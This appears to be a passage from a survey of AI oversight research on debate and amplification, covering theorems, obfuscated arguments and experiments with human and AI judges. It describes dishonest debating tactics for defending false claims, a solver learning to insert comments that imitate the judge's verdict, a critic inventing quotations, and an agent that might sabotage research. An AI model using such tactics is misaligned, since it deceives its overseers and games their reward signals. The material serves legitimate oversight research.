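A small error rate becomes a serious problem when an answer depends on many subquestions. If each has an independent probability e of being wrong, and all n have to be right, the chance of a correct result is (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate and 200 subquestions, about the number of passages Wu and colleagues had in a book, that falls to 13%.

Suppose a checker reviews each answer, catches nine errors in ten, never rejects a correct answer, and sends every error it catches back for another attempt. The error rate per subquestion falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance that all 200 answers are right rises to 82%.

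| Check on each subquestion | Remaining error rate | All 200 right | All 2,000 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 13% | below 0.01% |
| Checker catches half of errors | 0.5% | 37% | below 0.01% |
| Checker catches 90% of errors | 0.1% | 82% | 13% |
| Majority of three independent answers | 0.03% | 94% | 55% |

The calculation is too pessimistic for many real tasks. A summary can still be useful despite a mistake about one passage, and a person who combines several lines of evidence may notice that one of them doesn't fit. The splitting program in the 2018 experiment similarly returned a question mark whenever its subanswers were inconsistent.

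The last row of the table, however, is too optimistic about AI, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If half of the errors come from subquestions that every copy gets wrong, voting leaves an error rate of at least 0.5%, and the chance of getting all 200 subquestions right is at most 37%, however many copies vote. Voting would give no protection against copies that were deliberately working towards the same wrong answer.

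Ought's strict rule rejected nearly every false claim, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. The arguments had about four steps each, so judges who wrongly rejected one valid step in five would accept about 41% of true claims (0.8⁴), close to the 10 of 24 that were accepted. Amplification needs overseers who can recognise correct steps as well as faulty ones, or it will lose most of its correct answers as the trees get deeper.

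The most striking success came from making the steps as small as possible. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small language model to solve a 20-disc version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, where even one error in 10,000 would have left about a hundred wrong moves. The researchers gave each move to a fresh copy of the model, discarded answers that were badly formatted or too long, and kept sampling until one answer had three more votes than any other.

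This shows that compounding errors are no fundamental barrier to very long chains of work. But the researchers supplied the strategy, and every move had one right answer that the model usually found. The puzzle is therefore much closer to the shuffles of 2018 than to designing a transit system. A transit designer has to decide which questions to ask, and few of those questions have one right answer. If copies of a model voted on how many people would use a new tram line, their agreement would mostly show that they make the same guess and would be little evidence that the guess was accurate.

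## Can an honest debater be sure of winning?

An honest debater can be sure of winning only with some kinds of argument. Researchers have proved that honesty wins when the debaters can write out the whole argument for checking, or when the argument would still hold with a few mistakes in it. They have also found a way to defend false answers that an honest opponent may be unable to expose. So the fifth claim, that the true answer tends to win when both sides argue as well as they can, depends on the kind of argument that supports the true answer.

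### The 2018 argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument until they reach a point the judge can settle, without listing everything relevant to the choice.

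Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the much larger class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

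On its own, the judge can solve only problems that take polynomial time. If one AI system supplies evidence, the judge can also confirm answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as the solution to an enormous sudoku. If a second system can reply, a claim has to survive every possible reply, and each further round adds another layer of replies. Irving and colleagues proved that with a polynomial number of rounds and perfect play, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE.

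For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She has to say how many are below 500 and how many are above. The true counts are 95 and 73, so to reach 170 she must give a false count for at least one half. Bob picks a half she got wrong, Alice splits it again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and test that one number.

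Bob, however, has to know the true counts. If the range ran up to 200-digit numbers, the debate would last about 660 rounds, which the judge could manage. But Bob would need around 10¹⁰⁰ steps to compute the counts with the fastest method the paper cites.

The theorem avoids this difficulty by giving both debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob can find the flaw in any false argument. It also assumes perfect play and a judge who is always right about the final point. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and said that debate's usefulness depended on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They worried that judges might believe whatever suited their existing views, and that slightly imperfect play might not be honest. They also thought training could go in circles if debaters became honest, forgot how to expose lies, and then lost to a debater who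 started lying again.

### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) on games in which people debated physics problems, such as the behaviour of a ball on a string, before judges who knew little physics. To qualify, a judge had to get all five questions right on a test of critical reasoning and at least one easy physics question wrong.

The researchers dealt with several dishonest tactics by changing the rules. They made evasive debaters state explicit claims in a fixed format. Some debaters used vague words and chose the meaning later, so the researchers let opponents question a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. (A saved copy of an AI debater could do the same job.)

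They found no rule that would stop obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing an error that neither debater can locate. Their simplest example is a number too large for anyone to factor. A quick test proves that it has prime factors, but a dishonest debater claims that it has none below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which.

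Barnes and Christiano also gave a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, and an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, only one of which is false.

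Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument of 1,000 steps. One step is wrong, but neither she nor Bob knows which. If Bob has to challenge one step, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the flawed one. He can truthfully say that the argument contains an error. But if Alice's argument were sound, a dishonest Bob could say the same thing, and she could refute him only by going through every step.

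Checking a sample hardly helps. If the judge checks 20 steps at random, all 20 will be correct every time in the sound argument and 98% of the time in the flawed one. A judge who started undecided would end up 50.5% confident that the argument was sound. The judge would have to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the error.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checking would expose it if it were false. The argument must therefore be either small enough to search or robust enough that it fails only if many steps are wrong. For example, if Alice's conclusion could be false only when at least 100 of her 1,000 steps were wrong, checking 20 steps at random would find an error 88% of the time.

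If debaters have only realistic computing power, debate can solve problems in the complexity class MA rather than PSPACE. For these problems, one side can write out a complete argument of polynomial length, and a judge can check it using some random choices. Limited computing power is a problem for amplification too, since a person may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer.

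The trials are strong evidence against a general guarantee that honesty wins, but weaker evidence about how often it would lose. They involved a small set of physics problems, and the researchers said they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden errors. An honest debater might also persuade the judge that an argument looks suspicious. This seems feasible in the factoring example, because the dishonest case depends on a task that everyone knows is hard. Barnes and Christiano thought it would be much harder in physics, where an expert may have only a feeling that an approach will get messy.

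### Writing out the whole argument

Later theorists have worked on both cases that Barnes and Christiano thought might be safe. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dealt with arguments small enough to search. In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

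If the reasoning takes T steps, the honest side needs computation at most proportional to T log T, which is little more than doing the task once. It wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument becomes. In the paper's example, where an AI drafts a legal contract, people would have to look at the same number of sentences whether the contract ran to ten pages or a thousand.

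This defeats obfuscation because each step has to be simple enough for a person to check. A person can't directly check "This number has no factor below X", and Alice would need an impossibly long time to break it into steps that a person could check. Bob can go through whatever she does write, provided he can predict how a person would judge each step.

People often disagree, so the researchers extended the proof to probabilistic human judgements. This version requires that if the probability of every human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final conclusion shifts by at most Kδ, for some constant K. The honest side's work and the number of human judgements both grow with K². In the worst case K is as large as T, and the method saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T.

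"Constant" here means that the number of judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, though it can still be large. With the figures in the published protocol, K = 1 would require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, because the judge has to estimate a probability very precisely. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, so the exact number matters little, but a practical version would need far fewer judgements. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) addresses the related question of how little of the transcript a judge needs to inspect.

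The main limitation of doubly-efficient debate is that somebody has to write out the whole argument in a form people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this form can be far longer than the AI's own reasoning. If its length grew with the square of the number of steps in the AI's reasoning, for instance, 10,000 steps would become 100 million. Doubly-efficient debate therefore gives up the original hope that debaters could explore only a small part of an enormous argument.

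### Estimating errors instead of finding them

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to that hope and dealt with robust arguments. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true. He doesn't have to find a false one.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
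4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a point that a person can judge.

Alice earns more the further Bob's estimate was off in the direction she named, and Bob loses the same amount. Smaller rewards in earlier rounds penalise him if his estimates are inconsistent with each other.

In the 1,000-step example, Bob can reject Alice's conclusion while giving each step a 99.9% chance of being right. Alice can't find the error either, so whichever step she picks, his estimate will almost always be off by only a tenth of a percentage point, and she will earn next to nothing. Bob therefore no longer loses for failing to find the error.

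The researchers proved that an honest Alice can secure a minimum score if she can answer all her own subclaims and her argument is stable. They also proved that for any dishonest strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average score lower. If training reaches the equilibrium they describe, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, where ε is a chosen tolerance.

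Bob's computation is "comparable" to Alice's only if she uses few subclaims in each round. It grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. Halving ε also quadruples the bound on his computation.

An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 1,000 steps that all have to hold, ρ is 1,000, and an error rate of 0.1% per step can be enough to overturn the conclusion.

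An honest debater whose only argument is a long, fragile chain of steps can therefore lose even though every step is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer kind of failure, because the protocol rejects some true claims but does not reward false ones on average. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a form a computer can check, and use debate for less formal evidence.

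The theory is new enough that it could still contain serious mistakes. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

### Could better rules do more?

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then simplified the method. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol, in which Bob only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. He doesn't need to estimate whether they are true.

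Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support some assumption, and that a majority would be enough to justify it. If there is no majority, at least a quarter of the papers she counted as supportive are not, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of catching her by checking one of the papers she counted at random. If she claims instead that 50 out of 99 papers support it, a single mistake could change the result. Bob points this out and she loses, even if she was right.

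The new guarantee covers each individual question, whereas the earlier one held only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier. But arguments with many levels still take many debates to check. If ρ is 4 and the argument has five levels, each debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a false claim, so about 3,000 debates might be needed for a 95% chance of exposing it. That is still far less work than checking everything, which would mean checking about 9.5 billion points if there were 99 subclaims at each level.

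Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do substantially better on these problems if the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask for it. In a chain of 1,000 separate steps that all have to hold, Bob and the judge must examine at least 900 between them to be right 95% of the time. Within this model, Barnes and Christiano were right that some false arguments are too hard to tell from sound ones.

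The result could overstate the difficulty for a real debater, who might have a good sense of which steps are likely to be weak. The researchers ask whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Stronger methods exist for verifying a computer program, but they require access to its code, and nobody has that kind of access to human judgement.

Two other results from 2026 suggest that the contest between debaters matters less than the structure of the argument. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents methods that use a single AI system and no opponent. According to Li and colleagues, these work when the result would not change if a small fraction of the human judgements were wrong, or when those judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) includes a proof that if the honest opponent needs little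 computation, the judge can in effect do the opponent's work, so an argument from one system can replace the debate with the same guarantees.

### From theorems to trained models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tried to work out what else developers would need to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, considered an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Their case depends on four claims:

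- The agent has become good at debate.
- Being good at debate means that it is mostly honest.
- It stays honest while in use, because training continues.
- The setting can tolerate occasional errors.

The theorems mainly support the second claim, and only under their own assumptions. The sketch is a plan for research and does not certify any existing system. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the sketch, write that it "has a lot more holes to fill". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists it among work on alignment safety cases, none of which had been formally peer reviewed.

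Training is the largest gap. The proof for prover-estimator debate shows that Bob has a good strategy, but its procedure for constructing that strategy needs the true answers, which nobody has. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar strategy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should make learning central to their work, since knowing that a winning strategy exists is not enough to supervise a model.

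The theorems also treat human judgement as the standard of truth. They allow for random disagreement, but if people consistently misjudge some kind of step, a debater can win by steering the debate towards such steps. Honesty may not be sufficient either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can follow the rules, say only true things and still use the transcript to pass on information it should not disclose.

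It is also unknown how many important questions have stable arguments that AI systems could find. Medical evidence from dozens of independent studies may be stable, while a security review can fail because of one overlooked bug. A model may also reach a correct answer without having an argument for it that a person could follow. Similarly, a doctor who has seen thousands of patients may recognise an illness correctly and still lose a debate about it to someone with a more persuasive explanation. Barnes and Christiano distinguished step-by-step reasoning, which debate can check, from knowledge that comes from seeing patterns in large amounts of data. Research on eliciting latent knowledge later addressed the second kind.

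## What have debate experiments with human and AI judges found?

Debate has helped judges most reliably when the debaters could show them evidence the judges could not otherwise see. It has helped less reliably when judges had all the material but lacked the ability or knowledge to use it, which is the situation debate was designed for. The fifth claim, that a judge who knows less than the debaters tends to choose the true answer, therefore has experimental support, but much of it comes from the first, easier situation.

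Most of these experiments measure how often a judge reaches the right answer after a debate. They compare this with how often the judge is right when working alone, and often with results from consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Consultancy stands in for ordinary RLHF, in which nobody argues against the model's output.

### Debates about hidden evidence

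In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested their debate proposal on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of each image. Two programs argued for different digits, one of them correct, by taking turns revealing pixels. The judge's accuracy was 88.9% with six pixels revealed this way, compared with 59.4% with six random pixels. With four pixels, it was 85.2%, compared with 48.2%. The dishonest program could choose misleading pixels but could not fake any, which gave the honest program an advantage that honest debaters lack in most arguments.

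The next experiments used hard multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a story to write the strongest case for a right answer and for a wrong one. Judges who had not read the whole story then chose between the two answers. Neither the arguments nor a second round of counter-arguments made the judges more accurate. Short extracts from the story did help, so the judges seem to have needed evidence more than arguments.

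Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success with longer exchanges. Their debaters were also people and could support their claims with genuine quotations from a story the judge could not see. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

The mistakes in that study suggested that debate would improve as debaters became more skilled. In debates, 46% of the wrong verdicts came from mistakes by the honest debater, which a more skilled debater would avoid. By contrast, in 52% of the consultancies that misled the judge, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled consultant would do better.

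Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found support for this with AI debaters and stories that the judges couldn't read. They made the debaters more persuasive by generating many arguments and keeping the ones that a judge model rated most convincing. AI judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which was encouraging because training models to win debates would probably make them more persuasive.

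The results were less clear when Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind (2024) added tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters could. Strong models debated questions about texts, mathematics, code, logic and images, and weaker models judged. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task, but they reliably did better with debate than alone only when they could not see the text. On the other tasks the results were mixed, and some judges did worse with debate than alone.

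Hiding a text from the judge is therefore a poor way to simulate a judge who is less able than the debaters. A judge who can't see a story can still understand a quotation from it, and one good quotation may settle the question, but seeing more of a proof does little for a judge who can't follow it.

### An easy comparison to beat

Comparing debate with consultancy sometimes makes debate look better than it is. The consultant usually must argue for a wrong answer half the time, and many AI judges believe whatever they read. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about the hidden-story experiments, describes an AI judge that believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

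A judge that accepts 90% of the cases it sees can't score more than 60% if half of those cases are wrong. Even if it accepts every correct case, it must also accept 80% of the wrong ones, so it rejects only a fifth of them. Debate avoids this problem by presenting both answers, whether or not the arguments help the judge choose between them.

The NYU Alignment Research Group therefore added two stronger versions of consultancy to its experiments to isolate the effect of debate. Another remedy is open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for its own answer. Some more recent studies use fairer comparisons like these, so their results are more informative.

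### Debate as a source of training labels

Training on debates requires a judge that can tell which answers deserve a reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with nothing hidden from the judge. A strong model either wrote a program for a competition problem or attempted an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, where the solver must work out a rule from examples of coloured grids. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed with the answer and argued for its view. A weaker model read both sides and decided whether the answer was correct. The experiment compared this with open consultancy, which had no critic.

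Macro-F1, the measure used to score the verdicts, gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 70% of answers are right, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 41%, because it never identifies a wrong answer.

| Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy, in points |
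|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Code | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | Code | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. This is valuable for training, since rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

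The difference in problem-solving ability between debater and judge does not explain the pattern. The last pair in the table has a larger gap than the third pair but gained nothing. Elasky and his co-authors found that two other things mattered:

- The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairs that gained nothing, it was about equally good.
- The judge has to check what the critic claims. In the three successful pairs, judges worked through the problem themselves in most of the transcripts reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one, because it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead.

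A good critic gives the judge something specific to check, such as an input that makes the program fail or a grid that breaks the proposed rule. One such criticism was enough, since further rounds of argument left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairs and did not improve the scores.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on five pairs of models. The puzzles were also much harder for the judges than the programming problems, so other differences in ability could explain part of the result. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a June account of the work, adds mathematics problems and concludes that debate helps once the judge's capability exceeds some threshold.

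We can also learn less about debate from this result than the paper's title suggests. In the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge*, a reader objected that the method was not really adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed. The critic was free to endorse the answer, so nobody had to defend a position they thought was false. The experiment is good evidence that an independent critic can help a weaker judge, but it doesn't test whether an honest debater beats a determined liar.

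### Experts who try to agree

Standard debate forces one side to keep defending a wrong answer even if the other side has convinced it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a cooperative format that lets either side change its answer. It used 620 difficult exam questions, many of them in science, on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. Each model looks for the point the disagreement depends on, reconsiders its confidence, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. A much weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

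Averaged over twelve combinations of models and question sets, the judges' accuracy was:

- 19.6% working alone;
- 49.2% after a debate;
- 57.0% after reading separate arguments from the two experts, who did not respond to each other;
- 62.1% after the cooperative exchange.

Exactly one expert was right on each question, so a judge guessing at random would have scored 50%, and these debates were no more useful than guessing. Judges did worse when the experts exchanged arguments than when they presented them separately. In a few combinations, the judge chose the right answer only about a third of the time, so the wrong side must have been more convincing.

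The cooperative format did better mainly because it left the judge little to do. The experts agreed on at least 96% of questions, and the judges accepted their answer almost every time. The format gave the judge no protection when the experts agreed on a wrong answer. Following the better of the two experts on every question would have given 64.6% accuracy, slightly more than the cooperative format achieved.

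This is useful evidence about how honest models can pool what they know, but weaker evidence about oversight. Jiang and colleagues assumed that the experts would follow instructions and reason reliably, and they considered both formats vulnerable to a model that did not. Debate was meant for that case, since a judge may not know which model to trust. The advantage of cooperation also depended on the judge. Cooperation led by 6.3 points for the weakest judges on one pair of experts, but debate led by about three points for two groups of stronger judges.

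### People and models with mistaken beliefs

The best recent evidence on human judges comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, one arguing for each statement, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants chose a statement before and after the debate, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

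In the debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). In the consultancy group, where a single model argued for its assigned statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily produce. The debates therefore seem to have corrected more false beliefs than they created.

The study's small sample limits the conclusions it can support. The percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 participants answering correctly before the debate and 53 afterwards, a net gain of 15. With that many participants, 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

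The tests don't support the researchers' further suggestion that the benefit carried over to related questions. People read a debate about one subtopic and then answered a question about another. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, but the test against chance gave p = 1.0 after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers point out that this final score was close to that of people who answered the question they had seen debated. But the uncertainty on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so it can't establish that the two are equal.

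Combining verdicts seemed to help. When the researchers grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = .028), although this was a reanalysis of existing answers. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy. Answers given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all answers.

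AI judges gave mixed results on the same debates. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% accuracy (p = .044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (p = .068) and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48% (p < .01). When the researchers instructed judges to hold true or false beliefs about each topic, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro became significantly more accurate after the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and its copies with false beliefs became less accurate. The paper's title is too strong, because debate helped some AI judges.

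Being told to hold a false belief may not be much like holding one. The judges were also told to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, so their answers may partly reflect how they weighed two conflicting instructions. The AI judges without such instructions already knew most of the answers, so debate could add little.

### Why the studies disagree

The table sets out the main differences between the experiments.

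| Study | Task | Debaters | Judge | What the judge lacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Handwritten digits | Search programs | Image classifier | All but six pixels | 88.9% with debate, 59.4% with random pixels |
| Parrish, 2022 | Questions about stories | People | People | Knowledge of the full story | No improvement from arguments |
| Michael, 2023 | Questions about stories | People | People | The story | 84% with debate, 74% with consultancy |
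| Khan, 2024 | Questions about stories | AI | People and AI | The story | People 88%, 60% alone; AI 76%, 48% alone |
| Kenton, 2024 | Texts, mathematics, code, logic, images | AI | Weaker AI | The text in some tasks, ability in others | Better than consultancy; better than the judge alone only with hidden text |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Code and puzzles | AI | Weaker AI | Ability | 7–16 points better than consultancy for three pairs, no gain for two |
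| Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | Difficult exam questions | AI | Much weaker AI | Knowledge and ability | 49.2% with debate, 57.0% with separate arguments, 62.1% with cooperation |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Little-known science and technology | AI | People | Knowledge | 41.3% before debate, 57.6% after |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Little-known science and technology | AI | AI without assigned beliefs | Little knowledge | From 6 points better to 25 points worse |

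The results are easier to reconcile if debate works only when the debaters have something to tell the judge and the judge can recognise that it is true. A story hidden from the judge meets both conditions, because the debaters have read it and the judge can understand what they quote. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 could already answer most of Carro's questions, so the debaters had little to tell them. The debaters had plenty to tell the small models that judged Jiang's exam questions, but those models could not identify which expert was right.

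Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate may work best when the gap between debater and judge is neither very small nor very large. They call this tentative because they did not vary the gap on its own. The human results complicate this pattern, because people benefited from debate even though they were presumably further behind Claude Opus 4.5 than any of the AI judges were. One possible reason is that people often have to choose between conflicting advice, whereas developers train models to answer questions directly, so judging a debate is unfamiliar to them.

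If the suggestion is right, success with today's models doesn't guarantee success with much stronger ones. A critic can help only if it knows more than the judge, but as the gap grows, the judge may be able to check fewer of the critic's true arguments. The theorists propose breaking an argument into steps small enough for the judge to check. The debates in these experiments were much less structured, so poor results from them don't refute the stricter protocols.

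More persuasive debaters can make judges either more or less accurate. In Khan's debates, making both sides more persuasive helped judges choose the right answer, because the stronger argument usually had genuine quotations behind it. Jiang's exam questions had no story to quote, and a fluent explanation of the wrong answer could sound as good to a weak judge as a correct one. It is hard to know in advance which case a new task will resemble.

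### What happens when models train to win

The original proposal was to train models on the outcomes of debates, but most of the experiments above involved no training. Anthropic (2023) described an early attempt at it, using a trained judge and debaters that practised against copies of themselves. This did not make judges significantly more accurate.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first success in making a judge more accurate by training debaters to win. The debaters argued about stories the judge could not read and were trained on preferences derived from a judge's verdicts. As they became better at winning, an AI judge became more accurate. Its accuracy did not improve when consultants, which argue without an opponent, were trained to be persuasive. This supports the view that an opponent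 matters, but only when the evidence is hidden from the judge, the setting where debate already worked best.

Training is expensive, so some researchers imitate it by selecting from many of a model's outputs. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, a model wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, formal mathematics and puzzles, and 50 criticisms of each solution. The researchers could then pick the solutions a judge liked best, as training would tend to do, and check whether they were correct.

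On the programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge preferred lowered accuracy, because the judge had weaknesses that led it to favour some wrong solutions. Showing the judge a criticism of each solution removed this effect. But choosing the most damaging criticisms was no better than using ordinary ones, so Arcadia Alignment measured no benefit from having the two sides compete. The experiment used few problems and could have missed a small benefit. A stronger critic might also help only once the solver has learned to fool an ordinary one.

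### Debate in full training

The most substantial test so far is Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Reward hacking means learning to exploit errors in the training signal instead of doing the task, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the AIME, the American school mathematics contest. The training worked as follows:

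1. The model writes a solution.
2. The same model, in the role of critic, argues against the solution.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest.

The judge never saw the right answers, which the researchers used only to measure progress. The comparison run had no critic, and the solver only had to satisfy the judge.

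Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions got worse. The solver learned to insert comments that imitated the judge's verdict, and about 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as well correlated with the truth as they were at the start, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, and a model trained on the right answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on an AI judge's opinion and training on the truth.

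The stability matters more than the two extra points because developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall on a task with no known answers. They need a method that doesn't require them to stop training at the right moment. However, the researchers trained the debate models at a quarter of the usual learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions. Slower training could explain some of the delay in reward hacking, though it less obviously explains the higher peak.

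In the same experiments, a critic with no length limit wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think this kind of exploitation probably happens by default. Limiting criticisms to between 50 and 150 words prevented it, but also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors fully.

Training did not make the critic honest either. It was told to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it received more reward for attacking them, and by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It found some real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems.

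When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its written reasoning, the critic began to invent quotations and accuse the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply brought final accuracy close to that of debates with the normal judge. This differs from Elasky's finding that further rounds add nothing, perhaps because replies matter more when training has taught the critic to bluff.

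Another experiment separates knowing the truth from getting a judge to accept it. The researchers used the right answers as a training signal for the critic. It learned well when rewarded for deciding correctly whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The fifth claim requires both abilities, and in this experiment persuading the judge was harder to learn.

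Yet a dishonest critic does not necessarily make the solver dishonest. Kenton and colleagues discuss a smaller 2026 experiment on easier problems, in which the critic learned to harshly condemn every solution. In one version it called the solution correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solver's accuracy kept rising, apparently because a correct solution was still its best chance of winning.

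Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training for debate overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak, probably because it was easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a mistake. They describe this as a mild test, since a model that acquired bad aims during training might be harder to correct than one told to mislead.

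So training can improve the answers even if the debates are full of bad arguments. That would be enough for a developer who only wants better answers and never shows anyone the debate, but a person who relies on the debate to decide whether to trust an answer would also need the arguments to be good.

Debate protocols with stronger theoretical guarantees have had little testing of this kind. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on one such protocol, prover-estimator debate, using questions about long texts with checkable answers. They reported that the incentives did not work as intended in practice, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

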